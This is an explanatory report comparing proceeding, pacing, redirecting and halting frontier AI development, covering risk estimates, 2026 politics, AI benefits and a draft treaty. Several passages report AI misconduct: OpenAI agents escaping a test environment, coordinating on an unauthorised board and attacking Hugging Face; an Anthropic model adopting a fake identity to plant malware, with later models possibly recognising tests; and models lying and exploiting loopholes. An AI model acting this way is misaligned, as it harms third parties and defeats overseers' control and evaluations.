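# Comparing the options of halting, restricting or proceeding with advanced AI development under extreme uncertainty

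## The decision, the four options and what extreme uncertainty means

Frontier models are the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. A small number of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build them using enormous amounts of compute, the chips and processing time used to train, study and run AI models. These companies, and the governments with authority over them, have to decide whether to continue development as it is, slow it down, stop it, or shift some of its resources to safety research.

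Advanced AI might bring very large gains in medicine, science and income. It might also cause a catastrophe, which in this debate usually means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI. The worry is mostly about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and much less about the models now on sale. Nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is or how large the gains would be.

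### The four options

Proceeding means continuing AI development with no new legal limit on capabilities or pace. US federal policy in the spring of 2026 is an example. The Trump administration's framework of 20 March called for faster deployment of AI across the economy and urged Congress to override state AI laws, according to *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), a hostile op-ed in The Progressive.

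A halt stops work that makes frontier models more capable. It is called a pause if it has a planned end and a ban if it does not. The best-known proposal of this kind is a 2023 open letter that, according to The Indian Express, asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 (then OpenAI's best model) for at least six months. Companies could have kept selling their existing models.

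Pacing lets capabilities advance, but more slowly or only when a developer meets specified safety conditions. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a version in which a model must pass checkpoints before development continues.

Redirecting resources moves money, staff or compute from capability research to safety research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested that a lab should give at least 25 percent of its compute to published safety research and at least 70 percent to customers. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models such rules and assumes that a lab left to itself puts half of its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety. On those assumed shares, the two minimums would leave capability research with at most a tenth of its usual share, so they would pace development as well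 as redirect resources.

Most of the options combine in this way. A pacing rule becomes a halt if a lab cannot meet the condition. A halt may or may not redirect compute to safety research. Gan distinguishes a pause in which all compute goes to serving customers, so that safety research stops too, from a pause in which safety researchers get the compute that capability research gives up. A lab could also move compute from serving customers to safety research and leave capability research alone, which is compatible with proceeding. Only proceeding and halting exclude each other, though a government could proceed now and halt later. Different actors can also choose different options at the same time. OpenAI paused training on its model GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks in 2026, The Indian Express reported, while the US government was still proceeding.

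### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Under risk, people know the odds, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past frequencies, as an insurer knows how many houses in a thousand burn down each year. Under uncertainty, the case is too unusual for either method. A person can still estimate a probability, but the estimate rests only on that person's judgement.

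Deep uncertainty is a worse situation, in which people cannot agree on the probabilities, the causal model or the value of the outcomes. With advanced AI, they disagree on all three. The disagreement over the causal model is probably the most basic. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes two camps of experts, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The camps disagree about what kind of thing they are forecasting, rather than drawing slightly different probabilities from the same evidence.

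No past frequencies exist to settle the matter. Forecasters like to start with a reference class, a set of similar past events that supplies a starting probability. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff set out to collect reference classes for superhuman AI but conceded that it is in a real sense unprecedented, so people can dispute the reference classes and looser analogies that are available.

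Nobody can check the forecasts afterwards, either. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasting respectable by having people predict something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) points out that this procedure fails when the event is the death of everyone. Tetlock is now involved in a project that also forecasts smaller AI disasters, down to the loss of a thousand lives, because people can observe those. This helps if small and large disasters have the same causes, but much less if an AI system that could take control would give no small-scale warning first.

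The catastrophe may also be irreversible, leaving no chance to learn from the first mistake. This is an argument for caution, but delay also causes irreversible harm, such as the deaths of people whom an AI-designed drug would have cured if it had been developed sooner.

### Expected value and hazard rate

The standard way to compare options with uncertain results is to calculate each option's expected value by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose, using invented figures, that not building superintelligence is worth 0, building it safely is worth 100, and a catastrophe is worth −10,000. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, building has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 10,000 = −405. If the chance is 0.5 percent, the expected value is 0.995 × 100 − 0.005 × 10,000 = +49.5. The expected value of building is zero when the chance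 of catastrophe is just below 1 percent, and negative when the chance is higher.

Now make the catastrophe ten times less bad, −1,000 instead of −10,000. The sign changes at about 9 percent. The trouble is that nobody can fix these values to within a factor of ten, or even a factor of a thousand, since they depend on whether one counts only people alive today or everyone who might ever live. The arithmetic is exact and the inputs are guesses at both ends. (Other decision rules use a range of probabilities, or none.)

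Expected value treats the catastrophe as a single chance event. Pausing and pacing change how long the world is exposed to danger, so models of them use a hazard rate, which is the chance of a catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. In Gan's basic calculation, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e<sup>−0.12</sup>, or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because the later months only count if the world gets through the earlier ones. A monthly hazard that sounds tolerable can add up to an intolerable risk, since the same hazard sustained for ten years gives a probability of about 70 percent.

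### What people have estimated

"P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) cites estimates ranging from 99 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI.

The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), falls between the high and low estimates. It questioned 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave an estimate in 2022 that people still quote, though it is now dated. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* polled 59 people attending a summit on existential risk in February 2026. At the low end, The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a study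 of 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction, along with other experts.

Two individual estimates drove much of the public argument in late 2026. One came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend). The estimate was Hubinger's own and not Anthropic's, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, and Hubinger rated the risk from current models as low. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, published the other estimate in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

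| Who, and when | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters and other experts, cited by The Irish Times | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 5% |
| The same survey | The same, within a set period | 100 years | Median 5% |
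| The same survey | The same, through human inability to control advanced AI | No limit | Median 10% |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI, barring an earlier catastrophe | By 2100 | 25% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 (*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | Median 25% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Above 10% |
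| Irving, October 2026 | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | No date; the next 2 to 10 years decide it | About 50% |

### Why nobody can simply average them

The rows describe different events. Hubinger's figure covers only outcomes in which everyone dies, while Samotsvety's covers a takeover that could leave billions alive. Even people answering the same question interpreted it differently. One respondent in the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this need not make the future bad. IST's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey of security experts, used a much lower threshold, defining a catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths.

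The estimates also cover different periods, which distorts the comparison. If we assume, for illustration, that the hazard stays constant, a 10 percent chance within a decade means a hazard of about 0.0009 a month, while the researchers' 5 percent within a century means about 0.00004. The percentages differ by a factor of two, but the monthly hazards differ by a factor of about twenty. Newspapers can easily misreport the period. The Irish Times reported Hubinger's "next decade" as 2030, which more than doubles the implied monthly hazard.

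Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, put the risk at 70 percent if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. Most estimates state no such condition, so each combines a view about the technology with a guess about what governments will do. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous but expects a halt could give a low number. A government needs a separate probability for each option, which is harder to get. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. If governments halt development only after a frightening accident, the risk will look higher in cases with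 a halt than in cases without one, even though the halt did not cause the difference.

Risk estimates depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event a close variant of the question researchers answered in 2023. The audience's median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent band, compared with the researchers' 5 percent. Some of that gap may come from small changes in the wording and two more years of AI progress, but people who choose to attend a talk or a summit on extinction are not a random sample.

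The big survey has a better sample, but its results also seem to depend on how the questions were worded. The median estimate was 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general, and 10 percent for the same outcome through loss of control. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different respondents answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the wording seems to have shifted the median by 5 percentage points, as much as the first estimate itself. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked.

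Another reason to doubt the respondents' forecasts is that they underestimated AI progress. In 2023 their combined forecast was that AI would need 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Three years later, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #189*. This doesn't necessarily mean the respondents also underestimated the risk of catastrophe, since faster progress could also produce better safety tools.

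The result of averaging these estimates depends on the method. The ordinary mean of 0.38 percent and 50 percent is about 25 percent, while the geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for combining probabilities, is about 4 percent. Within the 2023 survey, the general question had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Grace and colleagues reasonably defend pooling on the grounds that averages of many noisy guesses are sometimes quite accurate. But that works when the errors are largely independent and cancel out. If one camp is wrong about whether AI is a tool or an agent, everybody in that camp is wrong in the same direction, and the average is an estimate that hardly anyone holds.

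*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) concludes that governments should not act on these figures at all, because no validated model or method produces them and a democratic state owes an explanation to the people it restricts. Irving claims no precision for the 50 percent figure and offers it as a sign that the fundamental debates remain open. As the Ukrainian news site Glavred reports in *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, Irving says the figure came from taking the middle of a range of 10 to 90 percent, with no confidence about where in that range the truth lay.

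The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggest, but they disagree about what a government may do without a trustworthy probability estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think the lack of one undermines the case for burdensome restrictions. Irving thinks the evidence will arrive too late to use, and wants a pause now. The existing estimates cannot settle this disagreement, but they support using a wide range rather than any single point in it. An option that looks good only at 1 percent, or only at 50 percent, depends on a guess.

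### How the choice became political

- March 2023: An open letter signed by Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, among others, called for the six-month pause, without the signatures of Amodei or OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.
- May 2023: Many leading AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
- March 2026: The White House released its framework for faster deployment.
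- July 2026: A swarm of OpenAI agents escaped a supposedly sealed test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, an incident that The Week describes as having deeply rattled the industry.
- Early September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives", and Hubinger's estimate followed.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk quickly agreed.
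- Mid-September 2026: President Trump called the warnings "a hoax", and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that industries can "self-regulate".
- The same month: House Democrats demanded that Congress cancel its recess to pass AI rules, while the Republican senator John Kennedy proposed a compulsory "kill switch" for AI models.
- 3 October 2026: Irving's essay called for a pause.
- Early October 2026: Jay Clayton took charge of a new federal AI task force, and Mowshowitz judged the appointment "a great relief".

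## The case for proceeding without new restrictions

People who want AI development to continue without new legal limits disagree about the danger. Some think the chance of catastrophe is practically zero, so any limit would do harm and no good. Others take the danger seriously but think the benefits of AI are worth the risk, or that the proposed limits would make matters worse. Evidence that AI is dangerous badly weakens the first group's argument but has little effect on the second group's.

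### Who wants to proceed

Jensen Huang ran Nvidia, which makes the chips behind many frontier models, until resigning on 12 November 2026, as NVIDIA announced. In September, he said there was a "0 per cent chance" of the world ending in 2030 and that the industry should go as fast as it could without ever shipping unsafe products (Hindustan Times, *‘0 per cent chance’*). Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, points out that a few weeks earlier Huang had advised labs to pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two statements can both hold, because Huang objected to a coordinated slowdown and a lab can slow down on its own without anyone's permission.

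President Trump made much the same argument that month. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* recounts a phone call to Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, in which Trump said that AI would not take over the world and that people who attacked it might be helping China. Trump also posted online that the only control the country needed was a strong and smart president.

Other Republicans made arguments that could hold even if the danger is real. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that the US would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Two weeks later he hoped that any guardrails would be voluntary, according to Political Wire's *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are ‘Voluntary’* (2026). Vice President JD Vance told developers who thought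 they were building Frankenstein to stop. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, likewise said that companies with dangerous unreleased models should slow down on their own rather than ask the government to intervene, according to Business Today.

The reply is that companies have already promised to stop under certain conditions, but they decide for themselves when those conditions are met. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, collected these promises in an August letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Townhall's *Sen. Bernie Sanders Calls for a Total Pause in All AI Development* (2026) quotes the letter at length. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its safety procedures fell behind. In 2025 Meta said it would stop developing any model whose critical risks it could not mitigate, and OpenAI said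 it would halt at a critical threshold until it had strong safeguards. Sanders thinks it is now time to act on these promises. Apart from OpenAI's pause of a little over two weeks on Astra, the companies carried on. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, whom The Week quotes, calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which every lab would be better off if all of them slowed down but each has a strong incentive to keep going.

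By November Trump had moved to a position closer to accepting AI's risks than to denying them. In a CBS interview, he said "I don't mind guardrails", called the risks manageable, and objected to rules that would leave the US in "a deep second position" behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was almost completely good, with some bad elements that needed careful management. Accounts differ on what kind of regulation he said the US opposed. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* gives the word as "robust", while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) gives it as "globalist". Opposing robust regulation rules out strong American laws, whereas opposing globalist regulation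 might rule out only international ones. In both accounts Trump also rejected anything that would "control and stifle" the technology, so any guardrails he would accept are presumably light.

### Delay costs lives and prosperity

If advanced AI will cure diseases and make people richer, every year of delay means some people die who would have lived. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has expressed this argument as a calculation of life expectancy. Townhall made a simpler argument in response to Sanders, saying that AI has already delivered immense benefits and that they probably outweigh the risks. Researchers have measured some of those benefits quite well.

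The best evidence comes from a Swedish breast cancer screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two procedures (Gommers et al., 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

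Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. Interim results had shown a 44 percent cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to the medical news site ecancer. Random assignment makes it hard to attribute these benefits to anything other than AI. The results do not yet show how many lives AI screening saves, because some of the additional tumours it finds would never have killed anyone.

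Hurricane forecasts have improved too. Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). An extra day gives people much more time to evacuate. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, the meteorologist Michael Lowry (2026) compared the model with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by as much as 30 percent at five days, and roughly matched the official forecasts on storm strength. The comparison covers only part of one season and was not randomised, but it is a fair test because the forecasts were made before the storms arrived.

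New drugs are the benefit people mention most, but the evidence for them is the weakest. The most advanced example is rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with generative AI. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 71 patients received either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by about 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by about 20 in the placebo group. The groups were very small, and the trial's main purpose was to check safety. On 9 September 2026, Insilico dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial regulators usually want before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three or four years if things go well. AI can therefore find molecules worth testing, but nobody has yet shown that one can pass a Phase 3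 trial.

A halt on frontier models would not have prevented most of these benefits. The Swedish trial began recruiting in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and used specialised image-reading software that hospitals need to buy and train people to use. The hurricane model is also a specialised system, and forecasters already have it. Rentosertib needs patients and time. A halt would leave all three alone if the law carefully defined what it covered, but a crude limit, such as a ban on all new data centres, might not. Slow adoption is a bigger threat to benefits like these than a halt. Huang warned in July that "science fiction" fears could slow the adoption of AI, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026).

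Other benefits do seem to depend on stronger models. The mathematical results of 2026 came from the newest systems. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 models can design proteins with some help from specialised models. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026) reports that about 11 percent of the designs bound their targets in laboratory tests. Binding is only an early step towards a medicine, but a general model that can do this may speed up much biological research. Supporters of proceeding can also point out that today's specialised tools grew out of earlier capability research, which a cautious government could have stopped.

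The case against delay therefore rests mainly on future benefits. These could be enormous, but forecasts of them are based on about as little data as forecasts of catastrophe.

### Safety comes from building and using systems

Engineers usually make a technology safe by building it, watching it fail, and fixing what failed, and rarely by thinking about it in advance. On this view, researchers cannot study the faults of a model that nobody has trained, and millions of users will find problems that laboratory researchers would never think to look for. A pause would leave safety researchers without new failures to learn from, and their work would increasingly rely on guesswork.

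Huang offers a more optimistic version, arguing that AI gets safer as it gets stronger because developers use the extra computing power to make it more accurate (Ticong, 2025, *AI Isn’t Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia’s CEO Tells Rogan*). This is plausible for confident wrong answers, but greater accuracy does little to stop a model that understands its situation well and does something its developers forbade.

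A test from July 2026 gives the learning argument some support. An Anthropic model that the UK AI Security Institute was testing took on a fake identity and tried to get malware into an open-source project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute replayed the scenario, as people who trust in learning by building would expect. But the newer models also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the test.

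OpenAI's accident in the same month is harder to fit into the argument. According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), about 1,200 agents got onto an unauthorised message board and exchanged roughly 70,000 messages in a week, and around 700 of them then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI certainly learned something from the accident, but Hugging Face had not agreed to be involved. Because the agents broke out of a test environment, the accident would not have been prevented by Huang's rule against shipping unsafe products or by Amazon's position that companies should release models only after rigorous testing.

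Supporters of a halt also reply that researchers are nowhere near finished with existing models. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing and safety policies, holds that people can learn a huge amount about alignment by studying them. If so, a halt on new capabilities need not leave safety researchers short of work for some time. Learning from failure also works only when people survive the failure, so this argument for proceeding is strong for chatbots and weather models but weakest for the unsurvivable catastrophe at the center of this debate.

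### The forecasts are too weak to justify limits

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that no validated method produces the estimates of catastrophe is very useful to people who want to proceed. Huang dismissed the predictions as irresponsible and unscientific, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. Some evidence also supports this side. The International AI Safety Report found in 2026 that current systems were still far from the capabilities that could lead to a loss of control, according to Business Today, although the report came out months before the July incidents.

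Weak evidence does not support a figure of zero, though. Huang's "0 per cent", which covers only the years to 2030, is also a forecast, and a far more confident one than Hubinger's "above 10 percent". Anyone who rejects the high numbers for lack of a method has to reject Huang's too.

The other reply is that the risk need not be high to justify limits. *AI pause can be the best course of action*, a forum post, argues that a pause could be right even if the risk of ruin were only 5 percent. People often take expensive precautions against much less likely disasters. One commenter on the post worried that if campaigners demand a pause over one model after another and nothing terrible happens, the idea will be ridiculed by the time a dangerous model arrives. That is a good reason to choose carefully when to demand a pause, but a much weaker reason to have no limits at all, since it assumes that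 a dangerous model may well arrive.

### Limits entrench the leading firms

The largest AI companies may benefit from the rules their heads ask for. A licence or a compulsory audit costs a large company about as much as it costs a start-up, so it hurts the start-up more. National Review, in an editorial quoted by The Week, suspected that Amodei and Altman would benefit if the government entrenched them "as virtual utilities".

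Huang suspected that companies asking for a slowdown are really asking for relief from existing laws, including liability for harm their products cause, according to Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*. Townhall adds that frightening predictions are good advertising because they make the product sound powerful.

Some of this is probably right, and it is a reason to read carefully any bill that the leading labs help to write. But it concerns motives, and a self-interested warning can still be true. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to deliver a warning. Huang had a financial interest too, since he was selling chips that a slowdown would leave unsold.

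The effect also depends on the kind of limit. Requiring every developer to have a licence would protect the leaders, while a halt at the frontier would hold them still as everyone else catches up. A common complaint about slowing down, which appears in the debate over *AI pause will likely backfire*, is that it gives the least responsible developers an advantage. A single rule is unlikely to both lock in today's leaders and give their lead to reckless rivals, so opponents of limits have to say which rule they mean. Sanders's proposal, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violations, would not obviously benefit Amodei and Altman.

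### "Pause to do what?"

On 3 September 2026 Sanders posted some of the messages that OpenAI's agents had exchanged and demanded an immediate pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Sanders also quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents, but Patel promptly disagreed with the conclusion. Patel wrote that pausing now would increase the risk of an AI takeover, and asked "Pause to do what?", arguing that anyone who wants a pause needs a clear account of its purpose.

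Patel is less optimistic than Huang. According to Tech Times UK, Patel would support a pause just before an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI systems start improving AI faster than people can follow. Developers would use the time to check that those systems were well monitored, reliably aligned, and able to align their successors. Patel also doubted that a global pause could last long, and warned that computing power would accumulate during it.

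Sanders had invited the question two days before the post, in a Fox News op-ed that combined loss of control with jobs, electricity bills, the environment and children's mental health. The op-ed did not explain how governments would define or enforce a pause, or when work could resume, according to The Rundown's *Sanders takes his global AI pause proposal to Fox News*. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) had made a similar complaint about the August letter in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*. Combining these concerns makes it unclear when a pause should end. A breakthrough in alignment would be a reason to end a pause meant to prevent a takeover, but it would not lower electricity bills.

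Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, is pessimistic about what a legislature would pass. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* summarises his argument that present conditions are better than one could expect after a pause, since several developers compete, democracies control the chip supply chain, and little computing power is unused. He also expects any pause that passed to be unilateral and to lack important parts, such as export controls or limits on the models that companies use internally. A commenter replied that Sanders's bill for a moratorium on data centres already includes a ban on exporting advanced AI chips. That answers the point about exports but not the one about internal models, which matters more after July.

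Supporters of a pause have answered Patel's question, but they give different purposes for pausing. *We're Not Ready* proposes pausing until it is clear how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, then pausing again before the next dangerous step. This could take decades in all. A critic of *AI pause will likely backfire* thinks a pause is useful only if governments use it to build rules that will outlast it. Neither gives a schedule.

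*AI pause the case for ASAP* instead challenges Patel's timing. It argues that a pause has to start early because nobody can stop an industry at the exact moment when stopping becomes important, a point that is hard to dismiss. It also claims, more modestly, that a successful pause now is at least as likely to make a later one easier as to make it harder.

Patel's preferred time to pause may also be close. On 12 September, nine days after the exchange, Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI was speeding up progress across the industry, including at Anthropic. If that is correct, Patel and Sanders are perhaps only months apart on when to pause, and their remaining disagreement is about what to get done before work resumes.

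## The case for halting

Supporters of a halt give Patel different answers partly because they want different things. People use "pause" and "ban" loosely for at least three proposals, which differ in what would stop and what would allow it to resume.

### Three different proposals

The 2023 open letter asked for a short pause. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition that lasts until two conditions hold. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a ban with no end date. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques and understanding would cause human extinction. In November 2025 the institute's governance team published a draft treaty for such a ban, *An International Agreement to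 Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025).

| Proposal | What stops | What continues | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short pause (2023 open letter) | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Sales of existing models and work on weaker ones | A date, at least six months away |
| Conditional prohibition (*Statement on Superintelligence*) | Development of superintelligence | AI tools | Scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, plus strong public support |
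| Ban of unlimited duration (draft by Scher and colleagues) | Large training runs and research towards more capable general models | Existing models, specialised systems and chip production | A decision by the governing countries that the danger has passed |

A short pause can also last until a condition is met. In September 2026, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. A spokesperson then said that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI itself decides when those safeguards are good enough.

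The Statement has more than 71,000 signatures. The signatories include five Nobel laureates and public figures from both the left and the right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. A single sentence makes such a coalition easier to assemble because it leaves the difficult details open. The Statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree or how much public support is enough. *New Statement Calls for Not Building Superintelligence*, a sympathetic commentary, interprets it as forbidding only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. One signatory told The Daily Beast that it was not even "a moratorium in the usual sense" (*Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*). On this reading, a signatory who expects superintelligence in 20 years could support letting every lab continue, while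 one who expects it next year would have to support stopping them all.

Although the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues has unlimited duration, they expect it to last perhaps for decades and suggest what might justify lifting it. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems and broad agreement that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they don't trust it to be enough. The biggest practical difference from the Statement is that their draft prohibits steps towards superintelligence, rather than only superintelligence itself, because nobody knows which step would be the last safe one.

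### Why stop everywhere?

Advocates of a global ban argue that present methods cannot reliably make a superintelligence safe, and that a failure would be irreversible and harm everyone, regardless of who caused it. They conclude that development must stop everywhere. Critics differ over which parts of this argument they reject.

An automated training process, not a programmer, sets the hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, that produce a modern AI model's behaviour. Developers cannot reliably say why a model made a particular choice, and they cannot edit the weights to give it a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues add that developers have failed at easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models still lie and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite developers' efforts to prevent this.

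This evidence is suggestive but far from proof. A model that a clever user can trick is unreliable, but it doesn't necessarily have dangerous goals of its own. Lying, exploiting loopholes and the July attack on Hugging Face are closer to the feared problem. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they offer intuitions about why alignment is hard, not a full defence.

Huang and others who think safety comes from building and using systems reject the premise that present methods will fail. So do researchers who hope that AI will solve alignment for them. The draft argues in response that early systems may be too weak to solve alignment, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to rely on. The plan also requires either that the AIs doing the research are already aligned or that people can get honest work out of misaligned ones.

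Advocates of halting argue that superintelligence differs from the other dangers of AI because failure would be irreversible. Humanity could probably survive AI-assisted cyberattacks, mass unemployment and even a new biological weapon. But a system able to take permanent control might kill everyone, either to stop people from building a rival or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. People who see AI as a controllable tool reject this premise and expect failures that are expensive and embarrassing but fixable. July's accident does not settle the disagreement, because the agents escaped but everything they did could be repaired.

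If failure would kill everyone, a careful lab gains little by stopping while a careless one continues. It also makes little sense to race China for a technology that would destroy the winner. Trump and Johnson describe AI as a competition the United States can win, which assumes that the winner will keep control. Critics who fear a Chinese lead more than a loss of control therefore reject the claim that everyone would share the harm.

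A halt in only one country would delay advanced AI very little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Leicht's doubts about any real pause are an objection to the last step of the case for halting, which moves from what ought to happen to what governments could achieve.

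Supporters of pacing, including Amodei, also take the danger seriously, but they disagree with the ban's supporters about whether checkpoints could catch a dangerous model in time. The draft argues that they could not, because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous capability, and warns that by the time one does, it may be impossible to stop.

The argument also needs a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Yudkowsky and Soares treat extinction as the expected result, but the draft argues that even a 10 percent chance would justify a halt. It notes that nuclear regulators guard against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. It also cites the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform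 humans at every task, so most gave a lower figure. Anyone who thinks the benefits could be worth a 10 percent risk can accept every other premise and still reject the ban.

### What the draft agreement would ban

The draft puts the United States and China in charge. They would form an executive council that acts only by consensus, and a technical body under the council would run inspections and adjust the rules. Other countries could join and keep their AI chips under supervision. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed out.

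The rules limit training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform:

- Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and can use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, anyone can train a model without asking.
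- Further training of models that existed before the agreement is illegal above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

These limits are very low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about three times the maximum compute to train. A run at the maximum would have cost about a million dollars. In a post explaining the thresholds, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute admitted that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence needs. It described the ceiling as a gamble that 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would not be enough to build one, and compared the world to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but not how far.

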